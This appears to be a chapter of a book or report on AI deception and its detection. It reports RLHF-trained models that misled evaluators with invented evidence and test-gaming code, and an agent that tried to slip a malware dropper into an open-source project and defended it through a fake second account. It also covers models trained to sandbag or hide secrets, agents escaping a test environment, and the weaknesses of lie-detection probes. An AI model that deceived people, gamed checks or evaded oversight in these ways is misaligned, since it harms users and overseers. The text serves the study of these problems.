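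The researchers trained two versions of the question-answering model. One used a reward model built from judgments of similar answers ("specific"), and the other used a reward model built from the general preferences of chatbot users ("general").

| Task | Rise in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after RLHF | Wrong answers accepted, before and after RLHF |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, specific reward | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
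| Questions, general reward | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models hardly became more accurate. In the first row, evaluators ended up wrong more than half the time. Evaluators judging programs spent slightly longer on the later ones (558 seconds, up from 540) and wrote slightly more tests, so they hadn't become lazier.

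After training, the question-answering model defended its wrong answers with more consistent arguments and more convincing invented evidence, including statistics. The evaluators had access to the passages, but these averaged about 5,000 tokens (word fragments), which would take most people about 15 minutes to read.

After training, the model's programs were harder to read, so evaluators relied more on tests, which the faulty programs often passed. In one example, a program written after training passed 26.8 percent of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58.3 percent for one written before training, but it passed every test the evaluator thought of. The researchers had rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem, because evaluators in a pilot study had mostly relied on simple tests.

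These models could count as deceptive under the definition in section 1 because training rewarded them for being believed, even though nobody instructed them to mislead.

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, dispute that the experiment resembled ordinary RLHF. They found that the code cut off the stories so early that, by their estimate, 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward model never saw the stories at all, so training could teach the model only to sound right. When they reran the original training, the model gave the same letter, A or B, for about 98 percent of its answers.

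They then repeated the training with complete stories and a newer model, which they let reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, whereas the original model's had stayed near 50. When they cut the stories again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell while the reward rose. Wen's team told them it had limited the information deliberately, to reflect realistic human evaluation, but the published paper did not mention this limit.

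Chandna and colleagues reran only the version with the general reward model and did not repeat the study with human evaluators. They found that about a third of the problem descriptions in the programming task had also been cut off, but they did not retrain the model for that task. They accept the general claim that optimising for human feedback creates an incentive to mislead.

Their criticism is a good reason not to read the 24-point rise in accepted wrong answers as the normal effect of RLHF. It matters less for the finding that evaluators with a financial reason to be careful accepted many more wrong answers from a model that had learned mostly to convince. The flaw also resembles a real problem, since graders can reward little except persuasiveness when neither they nor the model can establish the truth, as with many long-term predictions.

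### Two AIs arguing before a judge

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in *AI safety via debate* (2018) that a second AI could help people check the first. The two AIs argue opposite sides of a question, a less informed human picks the winner, and training rewards each AI for winning. They conjectured that lying in such a debate is harder than refuting a lie.

Suppose a user asks whether a contract is safe to sign. One AI says yes, and a second AI, arguing against it, replies that clause 14 lets the supplier triple the fee. The user can check this by reading clause 14, without understanding the whole contract. If the first AI invents an explanation for the clause, it gives its opponent another false claim to attack, while an honest debater can support a true statement with other true statements.

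Having an opponent point out mistakes could greatly reduce how much of a long argument a judge has to check. Suppose an AI presents a calculation of 1,024 steps, one of them wrong. Its opponent points to the half that contains the mistake, then to the half of that half, and so on. After ten rounds they have narrowed the dispute to a single step, which the judge may be able to check.

Debate works only if the honest debater can find the mistake in its opponent's argument. A dishonest debater could build an argument so tangled that its opponent knows the conclusion is wrong but can't locate the flaw. This is known as the obfuscated arguments problem. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Jonah Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, 2025) gives rules under which an honest debater needs only about as much computation as its opponent. The proof depends on assumptions about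 how stable the argument is, and it concerns an idealised debate, so it doesn't show how well a human judge would do.

In the best-known experiment with human judges, Akbir Khan and colleagues (*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, 2024) had two AI debaters read a story and defend different answers to a question about it. The judges couldn't read the story, but they saw quotations that software had checked against it. People were right 88 percent of the time, compared with 60 percent without help. Weaker AI models acting as judges reached 76 percent, up from 48. Judges became more accurate when the debaters were more persuasive, whereas a single persuasive adviser can mislead people more.

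Visitors to the Italian science festival also chose between two AIs, but they did little better than chance. The festival chatbots could invent alibis that nobody could check, whereas Khan's debaters could show judges verified quotations from a fixed text. The tasks differ in other ways, so the quotations may not explain the whole gap, but they gave the judges outside evidence in pieces small enough to use.

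In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), Zachary Kenton and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested debate on a wider range of tasks, including mathematics, programming and logic, with AI models as judges. The judges were more accurate after a debate than after hearing from a single AI adviser randomly assigned to argue for the right or the wrong answer. They also did better with debate than alone when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed on tasks where the judge could see everything.

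Debate helped judges who lacked access to the evidence, because a debater could show them the relevant part. It was much less clear whether debate helped judges who had all the evidence but lacked the skill to use it, like the patient with his blood test. An earlier study of human-written arguments, *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Alicia Parrish and colleagues, 2022), found that people who read arguments and counterarguments for both answers did about as well as people who read none.

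Debate has had some success on subjects where people already hold strong opinions. Salman Rahman and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, had people judge factual claims about COVID-19 and climate change. People who heard two AIs argue opposite sides were up to about ten percentage points more accurate than people who talked to a single AI adviser. That comparison doesn't show how well debate would work if one debater were much more capable than the other, or if both had a reason to hide the same fact.

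### Scoring answers against other answers

In a debate, somebody still has to decide who won. Peer prediction, a method that economists developed to get honest answers from crowds, needs nobody who knows the right answer. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, adapted it to language models. It scores an answer by how much it helps to predict what other models will say:

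1. Several models, the participants, answer the same question.
2. Another model, the "expert", estimates how likely one participant (the target) was to give the answer it gave. Despite its name, the expert can be small and ignorant.
3. The expert reads a different participant's answer (the source) and makes the estimate again.
4. The source earns a score for the change.

The formula is

score = log P(target's answer, given the source's answer) − log P(target's answer).

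Suppose the expert first thinks the target had a 20 percent chance of giving its answer. A helpful source that raises this estimate to 60 percent scores log 3, or about 1.1. A vague source that leaves it at 20 percent scores zero, and a misleading one that lowers it to 5 percent scores about −1.4. Participants take turns as source and target, and the method averages the scores each one receives as a source.

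The method relies on the participants having learned about the same world. An honest, well-informed answer therefore gives clues about the other participants' answers, even mistaken ones, much as someone who has solved a tricky problem can often guess where others will slip up. A source that knows less than the target is much less useful to the expert.

Qiu and colleagues prove that when all the models start with the same beliefs about which answers tend to occur together, no participant can expect a better score by being dishonest if everyone else is honest. Other stable arrangements may exist, but none gives any participant a higher score. They also prove an approximate version for models that start with different beliefs, if the group is large and varied.

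In one experiment, researchers trained a model with 8 billion parameters (its adjustable internal numbers) on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it much less accurate. They then trained it on pairs of answers, one with a high peer prediction score and one with a low score. This recovered most of the lost accuracy, although the expert had only 135 million parameters. Training on a 7-billion-parameter model's direct grades worked less well.

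A small model that grades a large one is in roughly the position of a person checking an AI that knows more. Models used as direct graders did worse than random guessing at identifying deceptive models 5 to 20 times their size. Peer prediction worked even when the difference was more than a hundredfold, and it resisted deception better as the size gap widened. It took 20 to 80 hours of processor time for 37,000 questions, compared with 10 to 30 for direct grading.

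These experiments used models that researchers had instructed or trained to deceive. A system that is honest about nearly everything and lies about one subject would be a harder test. The scores are also relative, so the top-ranked answer may still be false. If every model learned the same mistake from the same textbooks, a model that honestly repeated it would score well.

The theorems cover a single participant that lies while the others are honest, not participants that collude. Copies of one model are likely to tell the same lie, so each copy's answer would help predict the others' answers, and the lie would score well. Peer prediction would work best with models from different developers, trained on different data, though even those may share sources. A user who asks two companies' chatbots the same question is doing something similar. He has reason to look further if they disagree,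 but their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because both may have learned from the same sources.

### The maintainer who refused the code

In July 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, was running a cybersecurity exercise with AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks on their own. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), one agent, running on Anthropic's Mythos 5, tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and invented people to argue for it. AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off the filters that normally block dangerous behaviour, but nobody had instructed it to deceive anyone.

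The project was myNetwork, a program that scans computer networks. Its developer's email address used a domain that the agent had also found in the test environment, so the agent wrongly concluded that infecting myNetwork would give it control of a target in the exercise (SC Media, *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent*, 2026). Under the name miraholt31, the agent submitted a change for approval by the project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept.

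Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who was looking for projects to contribute to, posted a warning that the change contained "a hidden malware dropper", code that installs malicious software. Reuters (2026) reports that the agent denied it, then created a second account under the name Lena Brandt, supposedly an engineer in Germany. It used that account to agree that the code was clean and to press the maintainer to accept it. The agent also edited the code to look harmless and claimed that the malicious part was left over from private testing.

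Demir told Reuters that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone." He ran the code in an isolated environment, where it could do no damage, and asked Anthropic's Claude to help evaluate it. The test and Claude's evaluation both supported his suspicion. Running the code gave him evidence that didn't depend on anybody's word, whereas the two opinions against him looked independent but came from accounts run by the same agent.

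He did not realise that he was arguing with an AI. "I actually thought it was a human because it was clearly lying to me," he said. He had examined the code before the agent began defending it, so he could check its denials against what he had found and see that they were lies. Mistaking the agent for a human did not stop him from keeping the code out.

Less is known about the maintainer's reasons. After Demir's public warning, the maintainer closed the request "for security reasons" and, according to SC Media, confirmed that it contained a malicious dropper. Reuters could not reach the maintainer, and neither account establishes whether the maintainer tested the code personally, relied on Demir's findings or had doubts before Demir spoke up. AISI credits a human maintainer with catching the code and also mentions a member of the public who opened it in isolation.

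The agent's behaviour came from unusual test conditions, and AISI is unsure when the agent understood it was dealing with real people. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of its 122 test runs, and no evidence of real-world harm. But it says that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance. In this case the vigilant person was a student who had been turned down for more than 20 internships and wanted something to put on his résumé.

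## Can machines detect the lies that people miss?

Demir ran the myNetwork code and asked another AI to evaluate it. Both checks worked because there was code to examine. A lie detector would examine the speaker or the speaker's words, so it could help when there is nothing else to check. Researchers have been building automatic detectors of human lies for about 25 years, and more recently they have started building detectors of AI lies.

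### Software that judges human statements

A typical program for detecting human lies learns from statements that researchers have labelled true or false. It turns each statement into numbers, such as how often each word appears, and finds the combination of numbers that best separates the true statements from the false ones. The researchers then test it on statements it has not seen. Loconte, Festor and colleagues (2026), in *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection*, reviewed 289 reports and pooled the results of 3,653 such programs. The average accuracy was 74.4 percent, with an interval from 71.2 to 77.4, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

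For an unbiased judge, that is a d' of about 1.3, compared with about 0.2 for unaided people. Blair's judges did about as well when they had facts about the situation. The wording of a statement evidently holds much more information than readers get from it, as Hartwig and Bond had already found with their formulas.

More advanced software has hardly raised the figure. Small language models trained further on labelled lies were about 3.5 percentage points more accurate than simple statistical methods. Large language models of the kind behind chatbots were 1.2 points less accurate, perhaps because researchers mostly gave them instructions instead of training them for the task. The literature search ended in March 2025, so the newest models are missing. Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70 to 75 percent, partly because trained people scoring statements by hand also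 reach about 70 percent.

The labels are a weak point in this research. Only 36 of the 289 reports used statements the researchers could verify, such as descriptions of an object or accounts of a mock crime. Another 110 assigned people to lie or tell the truth and trusted them to comply. In 75 reports, the researchers inferred which statements were lies, sometimes from the opinions of human raters. A program trained on such opinions learns which statements people disbelieve, and people distinguish lies from truths correctly little more than half the time.

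In some collections, the honest and deceptive texts also differ in ways other than honesty. About a quarter of the reports used a set of hotel reviews whose genuine examples came from the travel site TripAdvisor and whose fake ones came from paid online workers. A program can do well on this set by learning to tell the two groups of writers apart.

Researchers had tested only 24 percent of the programs on an independent data set. Accuracy in those tests dropped by only up to 4.7 points on average, but some programs did far worse. In earlier studies, programs that had learned to recognise false opinions did no better than chance on false statements about people's intentions. The programs also did badly on uneven mixtures of true and false statements. When nine in ten statements were of one kind, their predicted accuracy was 83.6 percent, while a program that always gave the more common answer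 would have scored 90 percent.

### Chatbots as judges

Most people do not have a program trained on labelled lies, but anyone can paste a message into a chatbot and ask whether it is honest. Markowitz and Levine (2026), in *Theory-Guided Deception Detection*, tested how well this works. They gave four language models 700 statements, including court testimony, hotel reviews, opinions about friends and interviews about cheating. Each model judged every statement with and without access to the main writings on each of seven theories of deception. (One was Levine's own truth-default theory, and he took no part in setting up the models or assessing the results.)

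The models were right 54.5 percent of the time with the theories and 54.6 percent without them, the same as people. The theories changed how often the models answered "truth" but not how well they told truths from lies. Models with Levine's theory believed 88.1 percent of the statements, and models with the verifiability approach, which looks for details somebody could check, believed 32.2 percent. The study contains 39,200 judgments but only 700 statements, so the averages depend more on the particular statements than they would if each judgment were about a different one.

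An earlier set of twelve experiments had Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash judge recordings of people. In one of them it caught 85.8 percent of the lies, according to Neuroscience News' *AI Can Spot Lies, But Not as Well as Humans Can*, which sounds like a great improvement on the human 47 percent. But it also classified only 19.5 percent of the true statements correctly, so it called 80.5 percent of honest speakers liars. The average of the two accuracies is 52.7 percent, and

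d' = z(0.858) − z(0.805) ≈ 1.07 − 0.86 = 0.21.

That is almost exactly the d' of the human judges in section 1. Gemini caught more lies because it accused nearly everybody. On interviews where human judges exceed 70 percent accuracy, Gemini was right 15.9 percent of the time when the share of liars was realistic. Accusing nearly everybody lowers accuracy that much only when most people are honest.

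Programs trained on labelled lies therefore detect lies much better than the chatbots an ordinary user can ask. The classifier that Candussio and colleagues fitted to their festival chatbots was one of these trained programs.

### Why an AI might be easier to examine

Loconte and colleagues left out lies told by AI models, which may be easier to detect. Researchers can ask an AI model the same question a hundred times without it remembering the earlier attempts, whereas a human suspect remembers the last interview. To establish what a model believes, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, asked it each question five times, with no incentive to lie, and counted an answer as its belief only if it gave that answer consistently.

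Researchers can also change one thing, keep everything else the same, and compare a model's answers. Suppose a company instructs a chatbot to promote its heater, and the chatbot says the heater is safe to leave on overnight. If the same model without the sales instructions says the heater isn't safe to leave on, the instructions probably produced the first answer. Detectives can't run this test on a human suspect, because they can't remove the suspect's motive. Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) accept this kind of comparison as evidence of what a model believes in *Telling FIBS*.

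Asking a question in a different form can elicit an honest answer even when the developer has trained the model to withhold it. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examined Chinese models, including DeepSeek's, that give false or evasive answers on censored subjects. The models answered much more honestly when the researchers asked the questions in other forms.

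Finally, researchers can examine what happens inside a model. A polygraph measures sweat and pulse, which respond to fear as well as to lying. A language model is a long calculation, and anyone who runs it can record every number in it. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026) of AISI call the intuitive case for detecting lies this way strong, because models probably represent somewhere whether their current output is honest.

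Even if researchers can detect a model's lies, users may not be able to. A user can repeat a question or open a fresh conversation, which helps if the lie comes from instructions in one conversation. If it comes from training, every copy will give the same answer, and the user would need to compare it with a copy from before that training, which they rarely have. Examining the model's internal numbers helps only if lying leaves a recognisable pattern in them, whatever the lie is about.

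### Follow-up questions and probes

Model lie detectors look for that pattern in several ways, the simplest of which is to ask follow-up questions. After a suspicious answer, the researcher asks the model fifty yes-or-no questions and records how strongly it leans towards "yes" on each. A classifier learns how these leanings differ after lies and after honest answers. The questions can be unrelated to the lie because the method relies on lying's effect on the model's later answers.

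A probe reads the model's internal activity. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it represents every word fragment as a list of thousands of numbers, called activations. Training a probe takes four steps:

1. Researchers collect answers that they know to be lies or honest.
2. They record the activations at one layer while the model produces or processes each answer.
3. A simple classifier finds a weight for each number, so that the weighted sum tends to be high for lies and low for honest answers.
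4. The researchers choose a threshold, often the score that only 1 percent of ordinary answers exceed.

For one number per position in the list, the score is

score = w₁h₁ + w₂h₂ + … + wₙhₙ,

where the h's are the activations and the w's are the weights. This costs almost nothing to compute once the model is running. Cooney and colleagues combined both methods in a probe that reads the activations at the moment when the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?"

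### Instructed lies and trained-in lies

Cooney and colleagues tested four detectors: the follow-up questions, the did-you-lie probe, an older probe, and a second AI that read the suspect model's written reasoning. They first tested them on lies that models told on instruction or under pressure, using 31 openly available models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters. All four detectors tended to do better on more capable models, which is encouraging because those models might have been harder to catch.

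They then trained 13 models to keep secrets, starting from two 27-billion-parameter versions of the Chinese model Qwen. One type knew the user's gender but denied knowing it. Another deliberately did badly on maths questions in English and denied doing so. Researchers had built such models before, but Cooney and colleagues found little evidence that the earlier models believed the opposite of what they said. A model trained to say that the sky is green is lying only if it still believes that the sky is blue. The new models' written reasoning showed their hidden beliefs.

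The table gives median balanced accuracy, where balanced accuracy is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and on truths. The first column of figures covers lies that the original Qwen models were instructed to tell.

| Detector | Instructed lies | Trained-in lies |
|---|---|---|
| Older probe | 0.85 | 0.52 |
| Follow-up questions | 0.85 | 0.50 |
| Did-you-lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 |

Two of the three methods fell to about chance when the model lied because of its training rather than an instruction in the conversation, and these are the lies that matter most for a deceptive AI. The third method, an AI that read the model's reasoning, still scored 0.82. But it had an advantage, because the researchers had selected these models for revealing their beliefs in their reasoning. A model's written reasoning also does not always match the calculation behind its answer.

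Part of the fall came from the threshold. AUROC, a measure that doesn't depend on a threshold, is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen lie higher than a randomly chosen honest answer, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Visitors to the Italian festival did the same kind of task when they picked the guilty chatbot out of two, and they scored 0.57. The older probe's AUROC fell from 0.91 to 0.75. The probe could still rank lies above honest answers fairly often, but the threshold set on ordinary answers was wrong for the new ones, and adjusting it would have been hard without already knowing which answers were lies.

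The follow-up questions and the older probe also did badly when the researchers instructed the models to keep the gender secret rather than training them to, so the kind of lie was what made detection hard for these two methods. The did-you-lie probe scored 0.85 on the instructed version, so its lower score on the trained version seems to come from the training itself. Both results come from only two closely related models. Lies that arise by accident in ordinary training might look different inside a model from lies that researchers put there, and could be easier or harder to detect.

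One of the secret-keeping models could be caught without a detector. When asked to translate "I was very pleased with the trip" into French, it used the feminine form, but when asked whether it thought the user was male or female, it replied that it had no information. A questioner who compared the two answers would have noticed the contradiction, much as Vrij's interviewers did by comparing suspects' drawings of a restaurant.

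### What probes respond to

A probe learns whatever separates the lies from the truths in its training examples, which may be something other than lying. Von Klinski and colleagues tested eight earlier probes on models playing characters who reject basic facts, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. They counted an answer as a lie if it contradicted what the model says as an ordinary assistant. It is debatable whether the flat-earther is lying, but the reader is told something false either way.

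Most of the probes did well at first, with AUROCs between 0.86 and 0.94 on Meta's Llama 3.3. But all the false answers in that test followed an instruction to play a character, and all the true ones followed an instruction to be a helpful assistant, so a probe could score well just by detecting the instruction. When the researchers placed true and false answers after the same instruction, several probes did much worse. The did-you-lie probe fell from 0.90 to 0.33, which means it usually ranked the true answer as more dishonest.

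Another test compared a correct answer that broke an instruction with a wrong answer that followed it. The model was asked to add 7 and 6 and give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer was in round brackets and the wrong one was in square brackets. Nearly every probe on Llama scored the wrong answer as more honest, and all eight failed at least one of three such tests. This is probably because chatbots learn both to be honest and to follow instructions, so the two usually go together in the examples.

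Von Klinski and colleagues then trained a new probe on simple facts, adding examples in which the model was told to give the wrong answer. They designed this training so that the probe would pass all three tests, and it did. Its AUROC of 0.98 on the characters is better evidence, because the training included none of them. The researchers expect that other misleading patterns remain. On one newer model, the did-you-lie probe passed all three tests but scored 0.17 on the characters.

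Lies also differ from one another. In *One Probe Won't Catch Them All*, Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) trained 2,000 probes for a small Google model and found that the instructions used to produce the training lies explained about 71 percent of the differences in performance. Across ten sets of deceptive answers, a standard probe had an average AUROC of 0.69, and the best single replacement reached 0.72. Choosing the best of 16 specialised probes for each set, such as one trained on concealment or on lying under pressure, raised the average to 0.80. They chose these probes after seeing the results, so 0.80 shows what is possible with perfect matching. On artificial examples where they knew the type of lie in advance, the matching probe beat the standard one for 12 of 16 types.

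A company worried about one kind of lie can use this, but users usually can't, because someone who knew what kind of lie to expect would already be suspicious.

The standard probe also raised false alarms on fiction and on some truthful answers. In one example, the model was instructed to protect Boeing's reputation, and a customer asked whether the company had known about software problems before two crashes. The model answered truthfully, but the probe flagged the answer as deceptive. Natarajan and colleagues suspect that the probe had learned to detect when a speaker departs from an assigned role.

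### The same words, true and false

The strongest reason to read a model's internals is that a lie and an honest answer can have identical wording, so neither a person nor a program can tell them apart from the text alone. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) studied models that answered "I do not know the answer" to hazardous questions. Sometimes this was true, and sometimes earlier tests had shown that the model knew the answer.

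The researchers built two kinds of direction, which work like probes but need no labelled examples of lies. For a persona direction, they had a model play deceptive and honest characters, then subtracted the average activations for the honest characters from those for the deceptive ones. For the knowledge direction, they asked the model 60 questions it could answer and 60 that nobody can, followed each with the same scripted denial, and again took the difference in average activations. The denial was false after the answerable questions and true after the others.

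The persona directions responded mostly to wording. One of them flagged 88 percent of the lies on Llama, but also 95 percent of the honest denials. The knowledge direction did better where the words were identical, with an AUROC of 0.79 on Llama, though the best of many randomly chosen directions reached about 0.73 by chance. The knowledge direction also beat the random ones on Mistral's model and, narrowly, on Qwen's, but not on Google's Gemma, which had only 34 lies to test. Combining the two kinds of direction gave mixed results.

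Hollinsworth and colleagues report much better figures. They collected 163,016 conversations of 28 kinds, labelled by whether they contained a statement the model had reason to know was false. They then trained larger probes that read several layers and many word fragments at once. In one test, two versions of a model denied having the same hidden goal, but only one of them had it. The best probe separated the two with an AUROC of 0.995, and at one threshold it caught 94 percent of the lies while flagging 3 percent of the honest denials. They say their probes also work in the setting where Cooney and colleagues found probes weak.

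If other groups confirm this, it is the best evidence so far that machines can detect lies no person could. The failures of the earlier probes also suggest more varied training data as the remedy. The main doubts are about scope. Nearly all the training conversations are artificial, and researchers planted the hidden goals in them. The probes are also designed to detect only statements a model believes false, not the technically true but misleading statements that GPT-5 favoured as an adviser.

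Even simple questioning remains competitive. In one lie-detection competition, the winner of the track that allowed access to the models' internals asked each suspect model to judge its own transcript. Al Zami and colleagues later compared their method with the competition's rankings, where it would have placed 16th of 30.

### What a 75 or 85 percent detector is worth

Programs that judge human statements score roughly 75 percent, and the better detectors score roughly 85 percent on lies that AI models were instructed to tell. If a detector is equally accurate on lies and truths, and one answer in a hundred is a lie, most of its flags will be false alarms because lies are so rare, as is also the case for human judges. The detector still helps a user decide what to check.

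| | 75 percent detector | 85 percent detector |
|---|---|---|
| Likelihood ratio of a flag | 3 | 5.7 |
| Flags that are right | 2.9% | 5.4% |
| Answers flagged | 25.5% | 15.7% |
| Lies among the flagged answers, as a share of all lies | 75% | 85% |

A user who accused the chatbot of lying at every flag would be wrong at least 94 times in 100. A mediocre detector is better used to choose which answers to look up, provided they can be checked. With the 85 percent detector, a user would check about 16 answers in 100 and find 85 percent of the lies, whereas checking 16 at random would find 16 percent. But someone who asks twenty questions a day would still get about three false alarms daily, and many people would stop looking after a week.

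The table also assumes that every lie has the same chance of being caught, but the work on different kinds of lie suggests otherwise. A detector may average 85 percent on a test with two kinds of lie by catching nearly all of one kind and almost none of the other, and running it again will not help with a lie it cannot recognise.

Developers who monitor millions of conversations want a false alarm rate far below 15 percent, but lowering it that much means missing many more lies. If its scores follow the usual bell curves, a detector with an AUROC of 0.90 has a d' of about 1.8 and would catch only about 30 percent of lies when set to flag 1 percent of truths. Al Zami and colleagues found that at this setting none of their detectors caught more than 47 percent of the lies on any model. *AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe on AI agents that falsified information. The probe's AUROC was 0.979,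 where 1 is perfect, but it caught only 56.8 percent of the cases when set to flag 2 percent of harmless turns and 18.9 percent when set to flag 1 percent.

How people respond to a detector matters too. Loconte and colleagues cite experiments in which human involvement made an accurate detector's verdicts worse, and others in which people relied too much on a machine's advice.

### Who runs the detector

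Users of a commercial chatbot see only its answers, so they cannot run a probe on it. The developer can, and researchers can probe models whose parameters are public. Most users therefore have to trust a company's statement that its model passed a lie detector, and the company has an interest in that being true.

Independent checks matter even when researchers are honest. A group at Apollo Research reported that a probe caught at least 96 percent of lies while flagging 1 percent of ordinary answers. Cooney and colleagues repeated the work and found a discrepancy in the code that set the threshold. After they corrected it, the probe caught 73.2 percent of lies.

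Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, measured what an outside auditor would need. They trained detectors on four openly available models, varying the detector's size, how many answers it learned from and how much of the model's internals it could see. For lie detection, access to one internal layer mattered most, while more data and larger detectors helped modestly. Seeing more layers did not always help with kinds of lies the detector had not trained on. An auditor might therefore do useful work with far less than full access. Companies resist access because it can expose trade secrets and private data, so they could be more willing to agree to a limited form of it.

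The same authors describe how little access outsiders received after OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Three researchers carried out the only external investigation, working for six days at OpenAI's offices. They had seven questions agreed in advance, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. They were not allowed to query the main model involved, so they could not check its answers by repeating questions.
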